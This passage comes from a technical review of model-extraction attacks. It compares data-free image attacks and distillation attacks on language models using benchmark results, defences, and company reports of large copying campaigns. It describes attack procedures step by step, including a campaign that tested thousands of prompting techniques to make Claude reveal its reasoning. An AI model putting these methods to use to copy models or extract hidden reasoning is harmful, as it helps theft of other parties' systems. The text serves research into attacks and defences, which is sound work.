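| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% |
| 10 of those classes | 85.53% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.83% |
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% |

The 40 classes include flowers, furniture and trees, and exclude anything close to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The drawn images contain overlapping triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on a plain background, blurred and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Real photographs of house numbers did no better than these drawings, and cutting the 40 classes of photographs to ten removed most of their advantage, so variety seems to matter more than realism here.

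The drawings need variety too. Against another CIFAR-10 victim, large shapes gave 80.34%, small ones 56.30% and a mixture 85.92%.

### Gradients against photographs on CIFAR-100

Sanyal and colleagues also compared DFMS-HL with DeGAN on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The victim had 78.52% accuracy, and DFMS-HL had 10 million queries.

| Method | Images used as the prior | What the victim reveals | Substitute's accuracy |
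|---|---|---|---|
| DeGAN | CIFAR-10 | Gradients and probabilities | 75.62% |
| DFMS-HL | CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 72.83% |
| DFMS-HL | Drawn shapes | Hard labels | 43.56% |

Losing both the gradients and the probabilities lowered the score by 2.8 points, while replacing the photographs with drawings lowered it by 29.3. On these figures, the prior mattered about ten times as much as the gradient.

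That ratio favors the prior too much, for two reasons. First, DeGAN does not make the best use of gradients. It trains its generator once, before the student exists, so it cannot target the student's errors as MEGEX does, and DFMS-HL may recover some of what it loses by updating its generator throughout the attack. Second, the drawn shapes are a weak baseline. With 10 million hard-label queries and no images, DisGUIDE later reached 58.72% on CIFAR-100 and CaBaGe reached 64.45%. Compared with those attacks, CIFAR-10 photographs add roughly 8 to 14 points, still several times the 2.8.

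The table also lacks a fourth row, for DeGAN with drawn shapes, which would show whether gradients can make up for a poor prior. The closest evidence comes from Addepalli and colleagues, who tested DeGAN using exact gradients from a CIFAR-10 teacher with 83.02% accuracy. The student reached 80.55% when the prior was 90 classes of CIFAR-100, 55.05% when it was house numbers, and 23.26% when it was random noise.

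Gradients can be useful without good images, since MEGEX reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10 with gradients and no images. A bad prior can be worse than no prior, though, because DeGAN's adversarial loss pulls the generator towards whatever the prior contains. If the prior is noise, the discriminator penalises the generator for making anything else, and the gradients have to counteract that penalty.

The CIFAR-100 result may not extend fully to other victims, because CIFAR-10 closely resembles CIFAR-100. Addepalli and colleagues call the two datasets related and count two overlapping classes, automobiles and trucks. The other classes differ, but both datasets come from the same larger collection, and an attacker would seldom find public images that match a victim's training images so well in framing, size and quality.

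Even so, the photographs were not enough on their own. When Addepalli and colleagues trained a student directly on CIFAR-10 images to copy a CIFAR-100 teacher, it reached 46.32%. An ordinary generator trained on the same images did worse, at 39.77%, while DeGAN reached 65.25%. DeGAN's score is lower here than in the table because the teacher was different. Photographs from ten classes presumably fall into a few of the teacher's 100 classes and leave many others nearly empty. DeGAN uses the teacher's gradients to generate images for those classes, while DFMS-HL uses the substitute's. Sanyal and colleagues did not try house numbers or faces as a prior for CIFAR-100, so it isn't clear how much of the 72.83% depends on the photographs being so similar.

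### Black-Box Ripper: evolution instead of gradients

DFMS-HL never asks the victim which images to make. Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, in *Black-Box Ripper* (2020), let the victim's answers guide the search but still need no gradient. They train a generator on public images, freeze it, and look for good inputs to it by trial and error:

1. Choose a class at random and draw 30 random inputs to the generator.
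2. Turn the inputs into images, send them to the victim and compare its probabilities with the ideal answer, which is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest.
3. Keep the ten inputs with the smallest squared error.
4. Make 20 copies of those ten, add random noise to each copy, and score the new images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to ten times, or until the best error is below 0.02, then train the substitute on the best image.

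If the chosen class is "dog" and the victim returns 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for wolf and 0.02 for cat, the error is 0.01 + 0.0064 + 0.0004, or about 0.017, and the search stops.

Blind mutation of this kind works on a generator's inputs because a small change there usually produces another coherent image. It would fail on raw pixels, where nearly every change adds noise.

The next table compares four methods against a CIFAR-10 victim with about 82.5% accuracy, using the same pair of network types. The public images come from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes.

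| CIFAR-100 classes | Knockoff Nets (no generator) | DeGAN (victim's gradients) | Black-Box Ripper (probabilities) | DFMS-HL (hard labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 80.5% | 79.0% | No figure |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.3% | 76.5% | 76.02% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% | 71.36% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 59.5% | 69.9% | No figure |

With 40 classes, the three methods that use a generator scored within half a point of one another, even though their access to the victim was very different. The gradient seems to have made almost no difference in that case.

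With the six-class set, which contains only roads, clouds, forests, mountains, plains and sea, Black-Box Ripper beat DeGAN by more than ten points without the victim's gradients. Searching separately for each image probably helped, but the generator may have helped too, because Bărbălău and colleagues used a stronger type than DeGAN's for this test. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

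Their tests with the search switched off isolate its effect. The victim classified ten monkey species with 77.4% accuracy. With a generator trained on celebrities' faces, the substitute reached 57.3% accuracy without the search and 69.4% with it. With a generator trained on cats and dogs, it reached 65.0% and 71.6%. The search therefore added more when the public images were less like the victim's. The images it found did not show monkeys. One showed a cat surrounded by leaves, which the victim classified as a common squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence.

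The main drawback is the number of queries, which Bărbălău and colleagues don't limit. One image can take 30 queries in the first round and 20 in each of ten more, or 230 in all. At that rate, 50,000 images would take 11.5 million queries and cost about $9,400 at the Amazon prices quoted earlier. The attack also needs probabilities. With hard labels, every image outside the chosen class gets the same error, so the error doesn't show which one is closest.

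### Searching a diffusion model

An attacker can now download a capable image generator instead of training one. *DiMEx*, from January 2026, uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion v1.5, which turns compressed noise, called a latent, into a picture. The attack leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and searches for latents whose pictures make the victim uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its output probabilities. This is meant to avoid the slow start of an untrained generator.

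A latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, over five times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so moving to latents isn't enough to make the search small. *DiMEx* searches over a much shorter list of numbers and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix to get a full latent. It searches using Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding high scores in few trials. A statistical model predicts the score of each untried point and how uncertain that prediction is. The attacker tries a promising point, updates the model with the result and repeats. The attack also makes slightly altered copies of each chosen latent and queries the victim with the images generated from all of them.

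The table shows agreement with the victim when it returns hard labels. STL-10 contains 96 by 96 pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Victim's dataset | *DiMEx*, 2,000 queries | DFME, 2,000 queries | *DiMEx*, 100,000 queries | DFME, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 35.6% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 25.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 12.4% | 80.8% | 79.4% |
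| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 59.4% | 40.0% |

*DiMEx* has a clear lead at 2,000 queries, but its substitute agrees with the digit classifier only half the time, which is too little to be much use. By 100,000 queries, DFME has overtaken it on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The prior seems to help most at the start and on CIFAR-100, the task with the most classes.

The DFME scores are hard to believe, however. With 2,000 queries, DFME can update its generator only once, and with 100,000 only 55 times. Beetham and colleagues got 68.40% accuracy from it on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and 20 million queries, yet *DiMEx* reports 85.2% agreement with only 100,000 queries. The victims in *DiMEx* started from weights trained on ImageNet. If the substitutes did too, that could explain much of their success, but *DiMEx* doesn't report whether they did.

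The search scores images by entropy, but a hard label puts all the probability on one class, so every image would score zero and the Bayesian model could not guide the search. *DiMEx* gives no other objective for hard labels and reports no results without the search, so the 52.1% may come more from Stable Diffusion's images than from the optimisation. With probabilities, for which entropy is a meaningful objective, agreement on SVHN was 65.4% after 2,000 queries.

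A search that refines its queries also produces a pattern the victim can detect. The same paper proposes a defence that checks whether successive queries keep moving in a consistent direction through the victim's internal features, and whether smaller models agree with the victim's answers. The defence cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 84.9% to 21.6% and reduced accuracy for honest users by 1.4 points. An attacker might hide the pattern by shuffling queries or spreading them over several accounts, but the paper doesn't test this.

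### Asking for the classes by name

The attacker can skip the search. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name. They generated 200,000 images per dataset and trained a substitute on them, using the class in the prompt as the label. They queried the victim only after this training, sending it some of the images and continuing to train the substitute on its hard labels.

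| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Substitute with no queries | Substitute after querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 80.6% | 81.51% (5,000 queries) |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.89% | 45.5% | 60.51% (150,000 queries) |

The CIFAR-100 result is impressive because DisGUIDE needed 10 million queries to reach 58.72%. At Amazon's prices, those would cost $8,200, whereas 150,000 queries cost $150. Neither figure includes the cost of making the images. Shi and colleagues report a much larger advantage because they also limited DisGUIDE to 150,000 queries, and it scored 1.27%. That score shows that DisGUIDE doesn't work on a small query budget, but its designers never claimed that it did.

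On CIFAR-10, though, most of the substitute's accuracy didn't come from the victim. The substitute had 80.6% accuracy before any queries to the victim, and the first 5,000 queries added only about one point. Accuracy eventually rose to 87.86% with 200,000 queries. Where the accuracy came from may not matter to an attacker who wants a cheap rival service, but it should matter to one who wants a faithful copy, because a classifier trained without the victim can't learn the victim's particular mistakes. Shi and colleagues report accuracy, not fidelity, so their figures don't show how much of the victim's behaviour the substitute copied.

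These pictures are made without the victim's gradient. The victim's output probabilities still raised accuracy to 88.8% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on CIFAR-100 with the same numbers of queries.

### Are these attacks still data-free?

Of the attacks in this section, only DFMS-HL with drawn shapes is data-free in the strict sense used here. MAZE-PD uses the victim's own images, the photographic versions of DFMS-HL and Black-Box Ripper use public images, and Stable Diffusion was pre-trained on a vast number of real images.

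Many researchers use "data-free" more loosely. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) requires only that the attacker have no data from the victim's distribution. It therefore counts several attacks with learned priors as data-free, including QUDA, which combines a weak generative prior with reinforcement learning, and LCA, which searches Stable Diffusion's latents. *DiMEx* and Shi and colleagues also describe their own attacks as data-free. Sanyal and colleagues even mark Knockoff Nets as data-free in their comparison, although all its queries are public photographs.

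Oliynyk and colleagues use the strict sense of "data-free" and argue that earlier work overlooked pre-trained models as a form of attacker knowledge, since their training images may resemble the victim's. But the boundary is awkward even in their own classification, which places Black-Box Ripper with the attacks that use unrelated real data and DFMS-HL with the data-free ones. The data-free label fits DFMS-HL's drawn shapes but not its photographs.

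The looser usage is reasonable for describing the threat, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion, but it is misleading for comparing methods. DFME starts with an untrained generator, so an attack that starts with Stable Diffusion should beat it when both are limited to few queries, even if its search method is no better. A fair test would give both attacks the same prior.

### When public images don't fit

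A prior can also mislead the attacker. Kariyappa and colleagues attacked a FashionMNIST victim whose accuracy was 91.04%. Their substitute reached 47.26% with handwritten digits and 62.91% with patterned noise, even though the digits, like FashionMNIST, are small grey images of single objects on a plain background. Addepalli and colleagues got 77.81% against a similar victim with CIFAR-10 photographs converted to grey. The substitutes differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that varied images are a safer choice than ones with a superficial resemblance.

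*DiMEx* gives medical and industrial imaging as the reason for avoiding public datasets, but it tests on images of house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. Shi and colleagues also use only everyday subjects, which Stable Diffusion draws well, but it might draw CT scans poorly. Prompting by class name also requires names that the image model can turn into relevant pictures, and a factory's classifier might return only "defect type 7".

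An attacker in this position has some reason for hope, since cat pictures were enough to copy much of a monkey classifier in the monkey experiment. But cats and monkeys share fur, eyes and outdoor backgrounds, and a scan may share no such features with any public photograph. For a specialised victim, a few real examples may be more useful than a powerful general generator. MAZE-PD's 100 images came from the victim's own training set, which makes the test easier than a real attack, but a rival hospital or manufacturer could still have 100 similar images of its own.

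## Does the same obstacle arise when the victim is a language model?

A language model takes text, called a prompt, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that sell access to language models hide the gradient, as image services do. But an attacker could do less with this gradient than with an image classifier's, and would need it less because suitable prompts are easy to find.

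### Why an attacker can't nudge a prompt

Forward differences and gradient steps both rely on small changes to an input. Making a pixel slightly redder gives another valid picture that looks almost the same. In a prompt, the attacker can only keep a word or replace it with another, and the replacement may change the victim's whole answer or make no difference.

Language models have input gradients. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with each of those numbers. But it is hard to turn the result back into words. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding is a single number, 1.0 for "good" and 1.8 for "great", with no word in between, and that the disagreement between victim and substitute at a point p is p(2.4 − p). At "good", the disagreement is 1.40 and its slope is +0.4, so the gradient correctly points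 upwards. Moving to 1.1 would raise the disagreement to 1.43, but no word has that embedding. The next word up is "great", where the disagreement is only 1.08.

The gradient could still help the attacker shortlist replacements. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 2 million possible single-token changes, far too many to try. But the attacker would have to test each shortlisted prompt on the victim, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is always a large change.

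Training a text generator is also difficult because the generator picks each token from a probability distribution, and ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through that choice. This is true even if the attacker has the victim's weights. The attacker can instead reward the generator for prompts that turned out to be useful, which requires a score for each prompt but no gradient from the victim.

### What one answer teaches

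A hard label names a single class, but a language model's answer can contain hundreds of tokens, and the substitute can learn from every one of them. The simplest attack trains the substitute to lower

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the victim's answer, and p is the probability that the substitute gives that token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. An answer of 300 tokens gives 300 training targets, although many of them are easy to guess. As with images, training the substitute needs nothing from inside the victim.

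The attacker also has a better starting point than someone copying an image classifier with an untrained generator, because anyone can download a small language model that already writes fluently, along with large collections of real questions. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* notes that random or task-agnostic queries can be enough to copy services built on BERT, an older language model. In the image setting, most substitutes trained on random pixels learned little about CIFAR-10.

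### Choosing prompts without a gradient

An attacker can send the victim a fixed pool of prompts or write new ones based on its earlier answers. Adapting prompts this way serves the same purpose as the generators in image attacks. The survey describes Lion, which uses a feedback loop to write hard instructions for the substitute to learn from. Lion needed 70,000 queries to distil a GPT-style model.

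*MapSteal* (2026) builds new prompts from the victim's answers alone. The attacker starts with a set of root questions and asks the victim to answer and explain each one. The algorithm turns each reply into new candidate questions and adds them to a queue. It considers how many follow-ups each root has had when choosing which root to pursue next, and continues until the budget runs out. The loop doesn't use the substitute, so it explores the victim's knowledge without looking for disagreement between the two models.

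In attacks on language models, the subject matter of the prompts plays much of the role that class balance plays in image attacks. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes knowledge that improves a copy on the attacker's chosen task from knowledge that barely helps. Grammar questions do little for a copy meant to be a medical assistant but are essential for one meant to check grammar. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that an attacker who wants one skill can concentrate the budget on it, while copying general ability takes prompts from many fields and usually a much larger budget.

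Better training can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *"Yes, My LoRD"* (2024) compared ordinary training on the victim's answers with its own method, LoRD. Both methods used prompts drawn at random from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, but LoRD's scores levelled off after about 87% fewer queries. Since the prompts were drawn in the same way, the reduction came from how the substitute learned.

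### A benchmark of six attacks

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six attacks in October 2026. The attacker saw only text, with no token probabilities. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the substitute started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. Four of the attacks drew on a shared pool of 100,000 prompts, 80% of them from real chatbot conversations and the rest from eleven public sets of questions:

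- SeqKD trains the substitute directly on the victim's answers.
- SODA starts from the SeqKD substitute and trains it to prefer the victim's answers to its own.
- LoRD also compares the victim's answers with the substitute's, over repeated rounds.
- GAD trains a discriminator to tell the two models' answers apart, and trains the substitute to fool it.

GAD resembles the adversarial game from image attacks, except that the network under training writes answers instead of queries.

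The other two attacks construct their queries. Model Leeching puts questions from the pool into templates and keeps only the final answer from each reply. QEDKS starts with three seed questions. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it expanded them into 498 questions from templates and 499 follow-ups to the victim's answers.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as the average over six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They measured fidelity by comparing the two models' answers to 3,000 other prompts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated texts score about 0. The table shows the four attacks they ran with three budgets.

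| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 | Fidelity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (fixed pool) | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA (fixed pool) | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching (templates) | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS (templates and follow-ups) | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

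Constructing queries did not clearly improve accuracy here. QEDKS had the best fidelity but was two points less accurate than SeqKD with 1,000 queries. That gap may not be meaningful, because SeqKD scored 58.29% in a separate experiment with the same models and budget. The more elaborate training methods did worse, with LoRD reaching 57.41% and GAD 55.80%, so LoRD's advantage on PIQA did not extend to this broader test.

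Using a hundred times as many queries raised accuracy by less than a point for SODA and lowered it for the other three attacks. The substitute could probably do most of the tasks before the attack began. Liu and colleagues do not report its starting score, so it isn't clear how much of the 61% came from the victim. With 10,000 queries, the proportion of repeated four-word sequences in the SeqKD substitute's answers rose from 12% to 46%, possibly because the training settings suited smaller numbers of queries.

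The ranking changed when the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the substitute started as Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training. QEDKS reached 63.34% and SeqKD 57.62%. Well-chosen follow-up prompts may help more when the substitute has more to learn. But QEDKS also trained with ten times SeqKD's learning rate and went through the data twice rather than once, so the prompts may not explain its higher score. However, Liu and colleagues turned off QEDKS's perplexity scheduling, which could have lowered its score. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which prompts are best, though it is good evidence that text-only attacks can run without the victim's gradient.

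### What the defences did

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences with the Qwen models and 1,000 queries. Three inspect the prompts in batches of 50. MMD, which checks whether a batch differs statistically from normal traffic, and SEAT, which looks for similar queries, both caught every QEDKS batch. Against SeqKD, MMD caught none and SEAT caught one in 20. Neither raised a false alarm, though the test included only four batches of legitimate traffic. Writing prompts to order therefore made the attacker easier to detect than using prompts from real conversations.

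Three other defences alter the victim's answers to make them worse training data. One, antidistillation sampling, favours tokens that should increase a substitute's errors. The owner can't see the attacker's substitute, so the defence uses gradients from a stand-in model, much as image attackers use their own models in place of the victim. Antidistillation sampling lowered QEDKS's accuracy by 3.5 points and SeqKD's by 0.8, but SODA's rose by 0.6. The other two defences changed accuracy by about a point at most.

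Methods for proving theft afterwards were unreliable. Radioactivity hides a statistical mark in the victim's answers and tests the substitute for it. The evidence was equally strong for a QEDKS substitute trained on marked answers and one trained on unmarked answers, so it did not come from the mark. DuFFin, which compares a suspect model's answers with the victim's, gave all three stolen models lower scores than a control model that was not involved in the attack.

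Diao and colleagues propose a defence against attackers with many accounts. It leaves the quality of each answer unchanged but uses the same random choices when different accounts ask similar questions. In its simplest form, 100 accounts all receive the same 1,000 answers instead of 100,000 different ones between them. This reduces the variety of the training data, which hurts the attacker whether or not they have the victim's gradients.

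### Prompts in reported copying campaigns

AI companies have described several large-scale attempts to copy their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of over 100,000 prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks and were apparently meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. The prompts focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. In one typical pattern, the attacker told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give its complete reasoning, then sent variations of that prompt tens of thousands of times. This approach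 resembles Model Leeching's templates.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives more detail about where the prompts came from.

| Company accused | Main material sent to Claude or collected | Exchanges that Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Coding and other long tasks, each with the same added instruction to write out the reasoning | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
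| Moonshot | Its own customers' requests, relayed to Claude | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Requests from selected customers who used coding tools | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Mostly reasoning already taken from Claude, sent back for cleaning | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Saved customer conversations and coding sessions, replayed to Claude | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
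| SenseTime | Other people's conversations with Claude, bought from data vendors | No figure |

Most of this material began as somebody's real work, so the attacker got realistic and varied prompts without having to invent them. Attackers also used synthetic prompts. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model, and Zhipu made security puzzles from public lists of software flaws. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI describes pipelines that combine synthetic data with large-scale cleaning and further training.

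These accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China has publicly rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The exchange counts measure how much material the attackers collected, not how much it improved their models.

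In at least one case, attackers searched for better wording. Anthropic reports that a lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, and then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Like Black-Box Ripper, this method uses trial and error on the victim's outputs, so it works even though a prompt can't be changed in tiny, continuous steps. The lab wanted to get more information from each answer, not to find questions on which the victim and substitute disagree.

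### How much would the gradient help?

No experiment described here compares the same attack on a language model with and without the victim's gradient, so there is no measurement comparable to MEGEX's gain of almost 12 points on CIFAR-10. The benchmark shows that attackers can collect prompts and train substitutes from text alone. None of the company reports mentions gradient estimation, although Anthropic says it published only a small sample of the techniques it saw.

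The missing gradient probably limits query design much less for language models than for data-free attacks on images. Attackers have plenty of realistic prompts, and even with an exact gradient they would still have to test replacement words one by one. Lack of access to the victim's reasoning may be a more serious obstacle. Several of the reported campaigns put great effort into obtaining it. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which gives a substitute model less to learn from, much as a hard label does.

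The gradient could still matter for a specialised victim, such as a bank's internal model, if the attacker doesn't know what to ask. Researchers could test this with the benchmark's victims, because their weights are public. One attacker would use the victim's gradients to shortlist prompts, and another would choose follow-up prompts using only the victim's answers. Both would have the same query budget, starting model and training settings.
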